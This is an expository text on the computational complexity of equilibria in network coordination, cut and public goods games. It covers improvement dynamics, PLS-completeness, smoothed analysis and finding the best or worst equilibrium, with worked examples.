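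A game can have an exact potential even if the two players on an edge receive different payoffs from it, as long as a single function of their actions changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever either of them switches. *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization* (Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos, 2025) studies a game in which each player either joins a task (1) or stays out (0). Joining pays 1 − t for each neighbour who also joins and costs t for each neighbour who doesn't, while staying out pays 0. If only one player on an edge joins, that player gets −t from the edge and the other gets 0. The game still has an exact potential, which is the sum over all edges of 1 − t if both players join, 0 if only one does, and t if neither does.

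### A run with four players

In this example of a cut game, four players each choose between two actions. The edges are AB with weight 6, BC with 4, CD with 4, AD with 2 and AC with 1. All players start at 0, so no edge is cut.

| Step | Who switches | Her gain | Profile (A, B, C, D) | Weight of cut edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | D | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 7 |
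| 3 | D | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 9 |
| 4 | A | 7 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 16 |

Now only AC is uncut, and no player can gain by switching. D switched twice and ended where she began, because C's move had changed what was best for her. The order of moves affects where play stops. If A had switched at step 2 instead of C, A would have gained 5, and play would have stopped at (1, 0, 0, 1) with a cut of only 11.

If all edges have weight 1, the potential is the number of satisfied edges. It lies between 0 and the total number of edges, and each improvement raises it by at least 1, so the players stop improving after at most as many steps as there are edges. On a 30 × 30 grid, that limit is 1,740 steps. *Max-Cut QAOA on Non-Hardware-Native Graphs via MinLA Surrogates and Configuration Recovery* (2026) gives this proof for cuts, and it also works for coordination games and for any number of actions.

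Players who sometimes make mistakes can leave a poor equilibrium. In log-linear learning, one player at a time reconsiders, and she picks each action with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), so a larger β means fewer mistakes. If the game has an exact potential Φ, the share of time players spend at each profile becomes proportional to e^(βΦ) in the long run. In the four-player game with β = 1, they would then spend e^5, or about 148, times as long at the equilibrium with a cut of 16 as at the one with a cut of 11.

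### Exponentially long runs

If the weights are whole numbers, every improvement raises the potential by at least 1, so the number of steps is at most the total weight. For the four players, this bound is 17. But a weight of 2^100 takes only 101 binary digits to write, so the total weight can be exponential in the length of the game's description.

Some games do take that long. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) constructs network coordination games in which 2n + 1 players stand on a path and have five actions each. From a certain starting profile, each step has exactly one improving move, which gains exactly 1, and play stops after 2^(n+3) − 7 steps. Each additional pair of players roughly doubles the number of steps, so 41 players need 8,388,601 steps and 101 players need about 9 × 10^15.

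Table passing solves these games easily. For the 41-player game, it needs 39 bags of three players, with at most 125 entries each. A long run of improvements can therefore result from the players' method even when an equilibrium is easy to find.

Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons proved that in a two-action game on any tree, including a path, every run of improvements has at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, however large the weights. With three actions, some runs on a path are exponentially long, but players might avoid them by choosing their moves carefully. Heimann and colleagues list as an open question whether three or four actions are enough to make every run long.

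Two-action games can also have long runs on graphs that are slightly more complicated than trees. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, review constructions of pathwidth 2 that have exponentially long runs even when the player with the largest gain always moves next. Their own construction has pathwidth 3, and every run from its starting profile is exponentially long. They conjecture that this is impossible with pathwidth 2. Some payoffs in their construction depend on three players at once, so it is not a network coordination game.

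### What PLS-completeness means

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class PLS in 1988 to study how hard it is to find a local optimum by any method. In a PLS problem, every solution has a value and a set of nearby solutions. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether some nearby solution is better and, if so, produce one. The task is to find a solution with no better solution nearby. Finding a pure equilibrium in a network coordination game is a PLS problem in which the solutions are the profiles, the value is the potential, and two profiles are near each other if they differ in one player's action.

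PLS-complete problems are the hardest in PLS, just as NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that weighted local max-cut is PLS-complete. The problem is to divide a weighted graph into two parts so that moving any single vertex to the other part would not increase the weight of the cut, which is the same as finding a pure equilibrium of a two-action cut game.

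Their proof also shows, without any unproved assumption, that some weighted cut games have starting profiles from which every run of improvements is exponentially long. This follows because the encodings in the proof preserve long runs. The path games of Heimann and colleagues have the same property, but these games can't be PLS-complete unless every problem in PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm.

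PLS-completeness also differs from NP-completeness. A pure equilibrium always exists here, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. If finding one were NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers consider unlikely.

An equilibrium is still easy to find in many cut and coordination games with large weights. If all players have the same actions and only want to match, they can all choose the same one. In a cut game on a bipartite graph, the two sides can choose different actions.

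For graphs in general, the difficulty of the two-action cut game depends on how many neighbours players have:

| Most neighbours per player | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|
| 3 | every run of improvements has at most about n² steps (Poljak) |
| 4 | from some starting profiles, every run is exponentially long (Monien and Tscheuschner); PLS-completeness is open |
| 5 or more | finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete (Elsässer and Tscheuschner) |

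The last result comes from *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010), and the "almost" in its title refers to the case of four neighbours. Michel and Scott later gave a much simpler construction of exponentially long runs for that case, but did not settle whether it is PLS-complete. Heimann and colleagues still described the question as open in October 2026.

These thresholds are for cut games without personal preferences. A preference acts much like an edge to one more player, so adding preferences lowers the thresholds by one. In two-action network coordination games with preferences, runs are always short if nobody has more than two neighbours, but some can be exponentially long if players have three.

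More actions make the cut game easier when players have few neighbours. With k actions and at most k − 1 neighbours, a player can always choose an action that none of her neighbours uses, so play stops once everyone has had a turn. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) proves that finding an equilibrium is PLS-hard when players can have k + 3 neighbours. With three actions, for example, the problem is easy with at most two neighbours and PLS-hard with up to six.

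### Randomised equilibria are hard too

A pure equilibrium is a special case of a randomised one, so finding a randomised equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one. For network coordination games, Cai and Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, but the complexity of finding a randomised one remained open. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding a randomised equilibrium is CLS-complete, even if every player has only two actions.

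CLS contains the problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class from the previous section that captures randomised equilibria in general games. The result therefore means that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium, pure or randomised, exists only if every problem in CLS has one. This is weaker evidence of hardness than PLS-completeness, because every problem in CLS might be easy even if some problems in PLS are not.

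The proof uses the expected potential, which is a polynomial in the probabilities x_i that each player i plays 1. It contains products such as x₁x₂ but no squares, because nobody plays against herself. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when no player can raise this polynomial by changing her own probability. The corresponding problem for polynomials with squares was already known to be CLS-complete, so Anagnostides and colleagues had to remove the squares.

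They first replace each square x² by a product xy, where y is meant to be a copy of x. But x and y may take different values, and a polynomial without squares always has a solution in which every probability is 0 or 1, though the original problem may have no such solution. They therefore add control players and two ways of reading off the answer. If some control player randomises, her copies must agree and their values solve the original problem. If no control player randomises, their actions encode a local optimum on a very fine grid, which an algorithm can turn into an exact solution.

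### Smoothed analysis

Exponentially long runs depend on carefully chosen weights, and in practice improvement usually stops much sooner. Smoothed analysis studies what happens to worst-case inputs after a little random noise. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice. Here, an adversary chooses the game, and then each edge weight changes by a small random amount. The parameter φ is an upper bound on the probability density of each weight. A weight spread evenly over an interval of length 0.01 has a density of 100, so a larger φ allows the noise to be smaller.

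To see why noise helps, consider a two-action cut game with weights between 0 and 1 where each player has at most four neighbours. A player's gain from switching is the total weight of her uncut edges minus that of her cut edges. Each edge is either cut or uncut, so she has at most 16 possible gains, and n players have at most 16n. Each of these gains has probability at most φε of lying between 0 and ε, whatever the other weights are.

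If ε = 1/(1600φn), the chance that some possible gain is positive but smaller than ε is therefore at most 1%. If there is no such gain, every improvement raises the potential by at least ε. The potential is at most 2n, since there are at most 2n edges, so play stops within 3200φn² steps. Without noise, the same kind of game can take exponentially many steps.

This calculation breaks down when players have many neighbours, because a player with d neighbours has 2^d possible gains. For general graphs, *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) instead considers long sequences of switches and proves that the switches in such a sequence are very unlikely to all bring only tiny gains. It bounds the number of steps by φ·n^(O(√log n)), compared with φ·n^(O(log n)) in earlier work by Etscheid and Röglin. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but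 far more slowly than an exponential. *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (2023) proves a polynomial bound for sparse graphs, where a few forests cover all the edges, and describes whether such a bound holds for every graph as a major open problem.

Complete graphs are also easier, since the noise affects the payoff between every pair of players. Angel, Bubeck, Peres and Wei gave the first polynomial bound, of order φ⁵·n^15.1. The best bound in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) is of order φ·n^7.83. For 100 players, n^7.83 is about 5 × 10^15, so this bound explains why the process doesn't take exponential time but gives little indication of how fast it is.

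The bound of Chen and colleagues covers all problems in which each weighted constraint involves two variables that each take two values. A two-action network coordination game is such a problem, because each entry in an edge's payoff table is the weight of a constraint such as "i plays 0 and j plays 1". The bound therefore applies if the noise changes every entry independently. For cut games with more actions, *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) gives a polynomial bound for three actions on complete graphs and a quasi-polynomial bound (n raised to a power of log n) for any fixed number of actions on arbitrary graphs.

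Even with noise, local search can take a superpolynomial number of steps if up to three players can switch together whenever this increases the total cut.

### When play can go round in circles

An exact potential requires the two players on each edge to influence each other equally. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player chooses +1 or −1. The weight W(i, j) measures how much player i cares about player j, and is positive if i wants to match j and negative if i wants to differ. Each player may also have a bias towards one action.

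Suppose A and B both play +1. A switches, then B switches, then A switches back, then B switches back. Their four gains add up to 4(W(B, A) − W(A, B)). Both players are back where they started, so if the game has an exact potential, the sum must be 0 and the two weights must be equal. Conversely, if the two weights are equal for every pair, the game has an exact potential, even if some edges are positive and others negative.

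If A wants to match B and B wants to differ from A, they are playing matching pennies and there may be no pure equilibrium. The same can happen when influence runs only one way. Suppose A cares only about B, B only about C, and C only about A. If each has two actions and wants to differ from the player she cares about, there is no pure equilibrium, because two actions can't alternate around a cycle of three.

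If each of them wants to match instead, there are equilibria, since all three can play the same action, but improvement may still never reach one. Start with A at 1 and the others at 0, and let C, A and B take turns in that order, each copying the player she cares about. The profile (A, B, C) goes through the following cycle:

(1, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 1) → (0, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 1) → (0, 1, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 0).

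A suitable starting point avoids this problem. In any two-action game where all influence is positive, one-way or not, the players can all start at −1 and take turns switching to +1 only if they gain. Each switch makes +1 more attractive to the others, so nobody who has switched ever wants to go back. The players therefore reach an equilibrium after at most n switches, however large the weights are. The method also works if the players form two camps, with positive influence within each camp and negative influence between them, because swapping the names of the two actions for one camp makes all the influence positive.

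Vanelli and colleagues studied games with both kinds of influence in which the members of one group all want to match one another, and their ties to each other are strong enough to outweigh influences from outside. They proved that the whole game has a pure equilibrium in which the group agrees on an action if, once that action is fixed, the remaining players have a pure equilibrium among themselves. The remaining players always have one if the influence among them is symmetric.

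### Splitting an edge's value unevenly

Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks*, study games where each edge may reward its two players either for matching or for differing. When an edge is satisfied, its weight can be divided between them in any fixed proportion. Players may also have personal preferences.

Some uneven splits still guarantee that improvement stops. Suppose each player i has a positive number γ_i and gets the share γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j) of her edge with j. With numbers 2 and 1, for example, the split is two thirds to one third. Let each satisfied edge add w/(γ_i + γ_j) to the potential, and let each player's personal preference add its value divided by γ_i. Whenever player i improves, the potential then rises by her gain divided by γ_i. This potential isn't exact, but improvement must stop because every improvement raises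 it.

Kleer and Schäfer proved that, for a fixed graph and a fixed splitting rule, play in which players always switch to a best response is sure to stop, whatever the edge weights and preferences, if and only if the rule is a generalised weighted Shapley rule. If both ends get something from every edge, these are exactly the rules whose shares come from one number per player, as above. If some players get nothing from an edge, the players must also be ranked, with a higher-ranked player taking the whole value of an edge shared with a lower-ranked one and players of equal rank splitting it by their numbers.

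When every share is positive, you can check a rule by going round each cycle of the graph and, at each edge, dividing the share of the player you are leaving by the share of the player you are going to. Suitable numbers exist if and only if these ratios multiply to 1 on every cycle. A tree has no cycles, so suitable numbers exist for any positive split.

Suppose that on a triangle each player gets two thirds of the payoff from the edge to the next player and one third from the edge to the previous one. Each ratio is 2, so their product is 8. If every edge has weight 1 and rewards matching, a player whose two neighbours disagree prefers to match the next one. This gives the same six-step cycle as one-way influence.

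This triangle still has an equilibrium, in which all three players choose the same action. Kleer and Schäfer showed that in coordination games with personal preferences and at least three actions, a pure equilibrium is guaranteed only under the same condition on the splits. With two actions, or without personal preferences, one exists under any splitting rule.

### When players see only their neighbours

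Counting single steps can overstate how long a large group needs to reach an equilibrium, because players in different parts of the graph can move at about the same time. Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2023) therefore count rounds in *On the Convergence Time in Graphical Games*. In each round, every player gets one turn to choose a best response to her neighbours' current actions, and an adversary picks the order.

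A network of computers that can exchange messages only with their neighbours can simulate best-response play with little extra time. After T rounds of messages, each computer has information only from computers at most T steps away. If no algorithm on such a network can find an equilibrium quickly, then best-response play can't either, and this holds without any assumption such as P ≠ NP.

On graphs with bounded neighbourhoods, a game's best responses either settle within about log* n rounds or need at least on the order of log n rounds. Here log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. It is at most 5 for any n up to 2^65,536.

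In the best-shot game, players who improve in turn reach an equilibrium within two rounds. Each player can produce something at a cost between 0 and 1, and she gets a benefit of 1 if she or any of her neighbours produces it. After the first round, no two neighbours both produce, because whichever of them moved last would have chosen not to produce. In the second round, any non-producer without a producing neighbour starts producing, and then no one wants to change.

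The minority game is the two-action cut game with unit weights, and a network of computers needs at least on the order of log n rounds to find an equilibrium of it. For a long time, the best known method was to collect information about the whole graph, which can take about n rounds. *Distributed Algorithms for Potential Problems* (Balliu, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes a fixed power of log n rounds on graphs with bounded neighbourhoods, for every problem in which each vertex improves its own part of a local potential. The computers exchange more than their current actions, so this does not show that ordinary best-response play is equally fast.

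In another game, players choose among k colours and get 1 if none of their neighbours has the same colour and 0 otherwise. If k is larger than Δ, the largest number of neighbours any player has, one round of best responses is enough to reach an equilibrium. If k ≤ Δ, best responses can take on the order of n rounds, because the improving switches may have to happen one after another along a long chain. There are at most n of these switches, since each raises one player's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers nobody else's. A network of computers can find an equilibrium much faster when k = Δ, so the slowness in that case comes from the way the players move.

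Hirvonen and colleagues suggest changing the incentives in such cases. They construct a new game in which each player's best response is to carry out her part of a fast algorithm, so everyone settles in one round. On a grid that wraps around at the edges, this gives neighbours different colours using only four colours. However, somebody must pay the players for following the algorithm, and each player has to know the network and the others' choices out to some fixed distance.

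## Computing the best and the worst equilibrium of a given game

When players take turns improving, the equilibrium they reach can depend on the order of moves. In the four-player cut game, one order led to a cut of 16 and another to a cut of only 11. To compute the price of anarchy of a given game, we have to find the highest welfare of any profile and the lowest welfare of any pure equilibrium. For the price of stability, we need the highest welfare of any pure equilibrium instead of the lowest. All three problems can be NP-hard even in games where some equilibrium is easy to find.

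### The best-shot game

In the best-shot game from the previous section, a player gains 1 if she or any of her neighbours invests, and investing costs her c, between 0 and 1. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2010) gives the example of towns deciding whether to provide a library when people can also use the one in the next town.

A player who invests gets 1 − c. If she stays out, she gets 1 when a neighbour invests and 0 otherwise, so she prefers to invest exactly when no neighbour does. A profile is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when no two investors are neighbours and everyone who stays out has a neighbour who invests. Such a set of investors is called a maximal independent set. It is maximal because adding anyone else would make two investors neighbours.

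A greedy algorithm finds an equilibrium. It goes through the players in any order and has each one invest if none of her neighbours has already invested. No two neighbours both invest, because the later one would have stayed out, and everyone who stays out has a neighbour who invests.

At an equilibrium every player gains 1, so with n players and k investors the welfare is n − ck. The best equilibrium therefore has the fewest investors and the worst has the most. For example, consider a star with one player in the middle and 10 around her, where c = 0.9. If only the middle player invests, welfare is 11 − 0.9 = 10.1, the highest possible. If only the other 10 invest, welfare is 11 − 9 = 2. These are the only equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 10.1/2 = 5.05. A greedy pass finds the best equilibrium if it starts in the middle and the worst if it starts anywhere else.

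Every player gets at least 1 − c at an equilibrium and at most 1 in any profile, so the price of anarchy is below 1/(1 − c). For c = 0.9 this bound is 10, and a star with 1,001 players has a price of anarchy of 9.9.

Even the best equilibrium may have lower welfare than the best profile. Suppose two hubs are neighbours and each has five other neighbours. With c = 0.9, welfare is highest when both hubs invest, at 12 − 1.8 = 10.2, but this is not an equilibrium because each hub would rather rely on the other. In the best equilibrium, one hub and the five outer neighbours of the other hub invest, and welfare is 6.6. In the worst, all ten outer players invest and welfare is 3. The price of stability is about 1.55 and the price of anarchy is 3.4.

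The worst equilibrium loses less welfare when the network is less lopsided. Dall'Asta and colleagues listed every equilibrium of a random network with 20 players and four neighbours each. Of its 128 equilibria, two have 4 investors, 25 have 5, 58 have 6, 42 have 7 and one has 8. Each investor serves only herself and her four neighbours, so serving all 20 players takes at least 4 investors. With c = 0.9, the price of anarchy is therefore 16.4/12.8, or about 1.28. In a second network, where a few players have many neighbours, the equilibria have between 4 and 12 investors.

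### Why the extremes are hard to find

Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, note that finding either the smallest or the largest maximal independent set is NP-hard. The worst equilibrium contains the largest group of players of whom no two are neighbours. Finding this group is hard because swapping neighbours and non-neighbours turns the task into finding the largest clique, a group of players who are all neighbours of one another.

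We can encode a logical formula as the problem of finding the best equilibrium. Each variable x gets three players who are all neighbours of one another. One stands for "x", one for "not x", and the third is a spare. Each clause gets a player whose neighbours are the players for the terms in that clause. The spare has no neighbours outside her triangle, so exactly one player in each triangle invests at any equilibrium. With 100 variables, every equilibrium therefore has at least 100 investors, and it has exactly 100 only if no clause player invests, which means that every clause contains a term whose player invests. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding the best equilibrium would also solve formulas quickly.

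Listing all the equilibria is practical only for small networks. A graph with n vertices can have up to 3^(n/3) maximal independent sets, and a collection of separate triangles has exactly that many. The maximum is about 1,500 for 20 players and 5.6 × 10^15 for 99. *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning* (2021) therefore uses heuristic search to look for desirable equilibria.

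Dall'Asta and colleagues describe a way for a planner who does not know the network to steer the players to a best equilibrium. The planner pays a random non-investor to invest and lets the others respond. The responses spread at most two links from that player and always end in a new equilibrium. If the new equilibrium has fewer investors, the planner keeps it. If it has d more, the planner keeps it at step t with probability t^(−εd) and otherwise pays the players to go back. For small enough ε, the probability that the process is at a best equilibrium tends to 1 as time goes to infinity.

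This guarantee is very weak in practice. The proof needs ε to be below 1/(md), where m is the number of equilibria and d is the gap between the most and the fewest investors. For the network with 128 equilibria, this bound is 1/512, so after a million steps the planner would still accept an extra investor 97% of the time. With a larger ε, the procedure is faster but may stop at a poor equilibrium.

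### Requiring certain payoffs

Instead of the best equilibrium, we may want one that gives certain players a minimum payoff. In the best-shot game, a player gets 1 at an equilibrium only if she stays out and a neighbour invests. If we require every clause player in the encoding to get 1, an equilibrium exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Even in a game that always has an equilibrium, deciding whether one meets such payoff requirements can therefore be NP-complete. Requiring certain players to invest is easy to handle. We check that no two of them are neighbours and start the greedy pass with them.

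Greco and Scarcello studied such constrained equilibria in graphical games in 2009. *Minimum Stable Cut and Treewidth* (Lampis, 2021) cites their work among the proofs that optimising over equilibria is NP-hard, even under strong restrictions. The problem remains hard when players can randomise, as *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (Greco, 2012) shows. Simple requirements can rule out every randomised equilibrium of a graphical game, and computing one that meets them is intractable.

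When the graph is close to a tree, requiring minimum payoffs for individual players does not make the computation harder. Before passing any tables, the algorithm deletes the local profiles in which a player gets less than her minimum.

### Tables that keep track of welfare

Table passing can also find the best and the worst equilibrium. Each table entry now holds a number as well as a combination of actions. For each player, the algorithm picks one bag that contains her and all her neighbours, and adds her payoff to the entries there, so that every payoff is counted once. When it passes a table on, it keeps the highest number for each combination of the shared players' actions and adds it to every matching entry in the next bag.

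The highest number at the root is the welfare of the best equilibrium. If the algorithm keeps the lowest numbers instead, it finds the worst equilibrium. If it keeps the highest numbers but skips the test for best responses, it finds the highest welfare of any profile. These three runs give both the price of anarchy and the price of stability.

In the evening-out game, the bag with Frank, Pauline and Robert has two entries that pass the test. If Frank and Pauline see the film and Robert the opera, these three get 6 in total. If they do the reverse, they get 3. George's and Mary's tables each add 2 to the first entry and 1 to the second, which gives welfares of 10 and 5.

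No other player's payoff depends on George or Mary, so they don't affect whether an equilibrium exists. But their payoffs affect which equilibrium is best or worst, and players like them can make the problem hard. Suppose every player in an arbitrary network is indifferent between two actions, and we add an observer for each edge who gets 1 if the two players on it choose different actions and 0 otherwise, whatever she does. Every profile is then an equilibrium, and the best one gives the largest cut of the network, which is NP-hard to find.

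For a given game on a graph far from a tree, Ismaili and colleagues proposed computing the highest welfare that an ε-approximate equilibrium can reach as ε grows. Their method returns a short list of pairs of ε and welfare such that every achievable pair is within a chosen factor of one on the list. A planner could use the list to see how much welfare the players would gain by tolerating a small incentive to deviate.

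### How much to remember about the neighbours

In general graphical games, a player's payoff can depend on exactly which neighbour does what, so the exponent of the running time grows with Δ. In the best-shot game, a player's best response depends only on whether any neighbour invests, so an algorithm can use a tree decomposition of the game's own graph without adding neighbours to the bags. For each player in a bag, the algorithm records whether she invests and, if not, whether any neighbour already removed from the bags does. This gives three possible states per player and at most 3^(tw+1) entries per bag, however many neighbours the players have, so a star with a million players needs at most nine entries per bag.

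The next table shows this on a path of five players, processed from left to right. Each cell gives the number of investors so far, depending on the state of the latest player.

| Latest player | She invests | She stays out and the player before her invests | She stays out and still needs an investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | impossible | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
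| 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 |

No player comes after the last one to invest, so only the first two states count for her. The best equilibrium has 2 investors and the worst has 3. With c = 0.9, welfare is 3.2 in the best equilibrium and 2.3 in the worst, and the price of anarchy is about 1.39.

If a payoff depends on how many neighbours invest, the algorithm has to store a count between 0 and Δ for each player. Combined with the player's own action, this gives 2(Δ + 1) states per player. For Δ = 20, that is 42 states, compared with a factor of 2^14 = 16,384 per unit of treewidth for the best general method. Maiti and Dey (2020), in *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game*, use such counts to decide whether an equilibrium exists in time Δ^(O(tw)), up to polynomial factors. They also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard for treewidth, so the bound probably has to depend on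 Δ.

Where two branches of the decomposition meet, the algorithm must add their counts, since a player with one investing neighbour in one branch and two in the other has three in total. Yang and Wang (2020), in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, use similar tables to find the highest welfare of any profile, but their printed formula uses the same count for both branches. Adding the counts corrects the method, which then takes polynomial time for any fixed treewidth. Yang and Wang also proved that finding the highest welfare is NP-hard in general, even on bipartite graphs in which any two players are at most four steps apart.

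### The worst equilibrium of a cut game

In a two-action cut game, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every player has at least half of her total edge weight cut. Welfare is twice the weight of the cut, so the worst equilibrium is the lightest cut with this property. Lampis calls the problem of finding it Minimum Stable Cut. The price of anarchy of a cut game is never more than 2, and a cycle of four players with equal weights reaches 2 because it has an equilibrium that cuts only two of the four edges. For most graphs it is lower, and computing it requires finding that graph's worst equilibrium.

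On a tree, neighbours can always take different sides, so the highest welfare is obvious and only the worst equilibrium is hard to find. Lampis proved that finding it is NP-hard, even on trees in which any two players are at most four steps apart, by reduction from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums. For example, the tree for the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 has a central player with four neighbours, one for each number, and each of these has one further neighbour. Both edges on a branch have that branch's number as their weight.

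The outermost players have only one edge each, so they always cut it, which contributes 18. This gives the players in the middle of the branches half of their weight, so they have no reason to switch sides. The central player needs at least 9 of her 18 cut, and a subset of the numbers adds up to exactly 9 (3 + 6). The worst equilibrium therefore cuts 18 + 9 = 27 out of 36, and the price of anarchy is 4/3. With 3, 4, 5 and 8, no subset adds up to 10. The closest sum above it is 11, so the worst equilibrium cuts 31 out of 40. Anyone who can find the worst equilibrium on such a tree can therefore decide whether the numbers split into two sets with equal sums.

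This hardness is weak, meaning it depends on very large numbers. If the weights are at most W, the algorithm can record, for each player in a bag, her side and the total weight of her uncut edges to players it has already dropped, which is at most ΔW. When it drops a player, it checks that at most half the total weight of her edges is uncut. For large weights, Lampis instead puts all of a player's neighbours into her bags, as in the standard method for general games.

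Lampis proved that the problem is NP-hard even if all weights are equal and nobody has more than six neighbours. The proof starts from a graph in which players have at most three neighbours, puts a new player in the middle of each edge, and gives each original player three extra neighbours with no other edges. The original players are then content on either side. In an equilibrium, a player in the middle of an edge cuts both halves if the two original players are on the same side, and only one if they are on different sides. The worst equilibrium therefore corresponds to the largest cut of the original graph. For example, the largest cut of a complete graph of four players has 4 edges. The new graph has 24 edges, and its worst equilibrium cuts 20 of them, so its price of anarchy is 1.2.

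Lampis also showed that the algorithms are close to the best possible. The lower bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which the time needed to solve formulas with three variables per clause must grow exponentially with formula length. In the table, o(x) is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with x, and polynomial factors are omitted.

| Weights | Running time of the algorithm | Running time that would refute the ETH |
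|---|---|---|
| at most W | (ΔW)^(O(tw)) | (nW)^(o(pw)) |
| any size | 2^(O(Δ·tw)) | 2^(o(Δ·pw)) |
| all equal | Δ^(O(tw)) | n^(o(pw)) |

The lower bound for weights of any size uses weights that double. Suppose a player has edges to three pairs of players, with weight 1 on each edge to the first pair, 2 to the second and 4 to the third. She must cut edges of total weight at least 7, which is half of 14. She can cut exactly 7 only if each pair splits between the two sides, because two edges of weight 4 to the same side already weigh 8. One player can therefore force many pairs to split at once, so the game needs fewer such players and has a smaller pathwidth. Handling more pairs per player increases Δ and reduces the pathwidth by about the same factor, so their product stays proportional to the length of the formula.

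If we accept approximate equilibria, bounding the treewidth alone is enough. Lampis gives an algorithm that finds a cut at least as light as the worst equilibrium, and in this cut no player can multiply her payoff by more than 1 + ε by switching sides. The algorithm takes (tw/ε)^(O(tw)) steps, up to polynomial factors. It rounds the weights it stores to powers of a number slightly above 1. With powers of 1.01, about 1,400 values cover every weight up to a million.

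The cut the algorithm finds is no heavier than the worst equilibrium, so dividing the weight of the largest cut by the weight of this cut gives an upper bound on the price of anarchy. The bound may be loose, and there is no obvious way to turn the approximate equilibrium into an exact one. *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* describes a similar problem for the best equilibrium, where near-equilibria can be much better than any exact equilibrium and are therefore unrealistic benchmarks.

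### Public goods games with other rules

In a binary public goods game, each player decides whether to invest according to how many of her neighbours do. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Yang and Wang found and repaired a flaw in the proof for the case where all players have the same payoffs. In the repaired proof, a player is indifferent if exactly three neighbours invest and otherwise prefers not to invest. Nobody investing is an equilibrium, and in any other equilibrium each investor has exactly three investing neighbours. Finding such a group of investors is NP-hard.

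This proof depends on indifference. Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, instead describe a game by a pattern of 0s and 1s, which gives the unique best response to 0, 1, 2 and more investing neighbours. The pattern of the best-shot game is 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. If all players share a pattern that starts with 1, the known results for undirected graphs are:

| Pattern | Pure equilibrium |
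|---|---|
| some 1s, then only 0s | always exists |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, alternating forever | polynomial time to decide |
| any other pattern with finitely many 1s | NP-complete to decide |

Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, proved the result in the first row, even if players have different thresholds. Suppose player i invests when fewer than k_i of her neighbours do. Let Φ be the sum of k_i − 1/2 over all investors, minus the number of edges between investors. A player who starts investing because only j < k_i neighbours invest raises Φ by k_i − 1/2 − j, and a player who stops because j ≥ k_i raises it by j − k_i + 1/2. Both increases are at least 1/2, and Φ lies in a range of polynomial size, so best responses reach an equilibrium in polynomially many steps. If edges can have large weights, an equilibrium still exists,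 but Klimm and Stahlberg proved that finding one is PLS-complete.

Gilboa (2023) completed the last row in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*. A simple example is the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on, where a player invests if exactly zero or two neighbours do. Four triangles in a chain, each sharing a corner with the next, have no equilibrium under this rule. If a shared player stayed out, exactly one of the other two players in each of her triangles would invest, so she would have two investing neighbours and want to invest. All three shared players must therefore invest. The unshared players in the two middle triangles then invest too, which gives the middle shared player four investing neighbours, so she wants to stop. Gilboa leaves open the patterns with infinitely many 1s and the games that allow ties.

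Mixing two simple rules can also make the problem hard. Maiti and Dey proved NP-completeness for games in which every player has three neighbours. Some players invest unless all three neighbours do, and the others invest if at least one neighbour does. If everybody followed the first rule, an equilibrium would always exist by the result of Klimm and Stahlberg, and if everybody followed the second, everyone investing would be an equilibrium.

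If benefits flow in only one direction, even the best-shot game may have no pure equilibrium. For example, none exists when three players form a cycle and each benefits only from the next one's investment, which gives the one-way cycle of the previous section. According to *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (2024), Papadimitriou and Peng proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete on directed graphs. The 2024 paper studies randomised choices and proves that, for every ε below 1/2, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which every action a player uses is within ε of her best.

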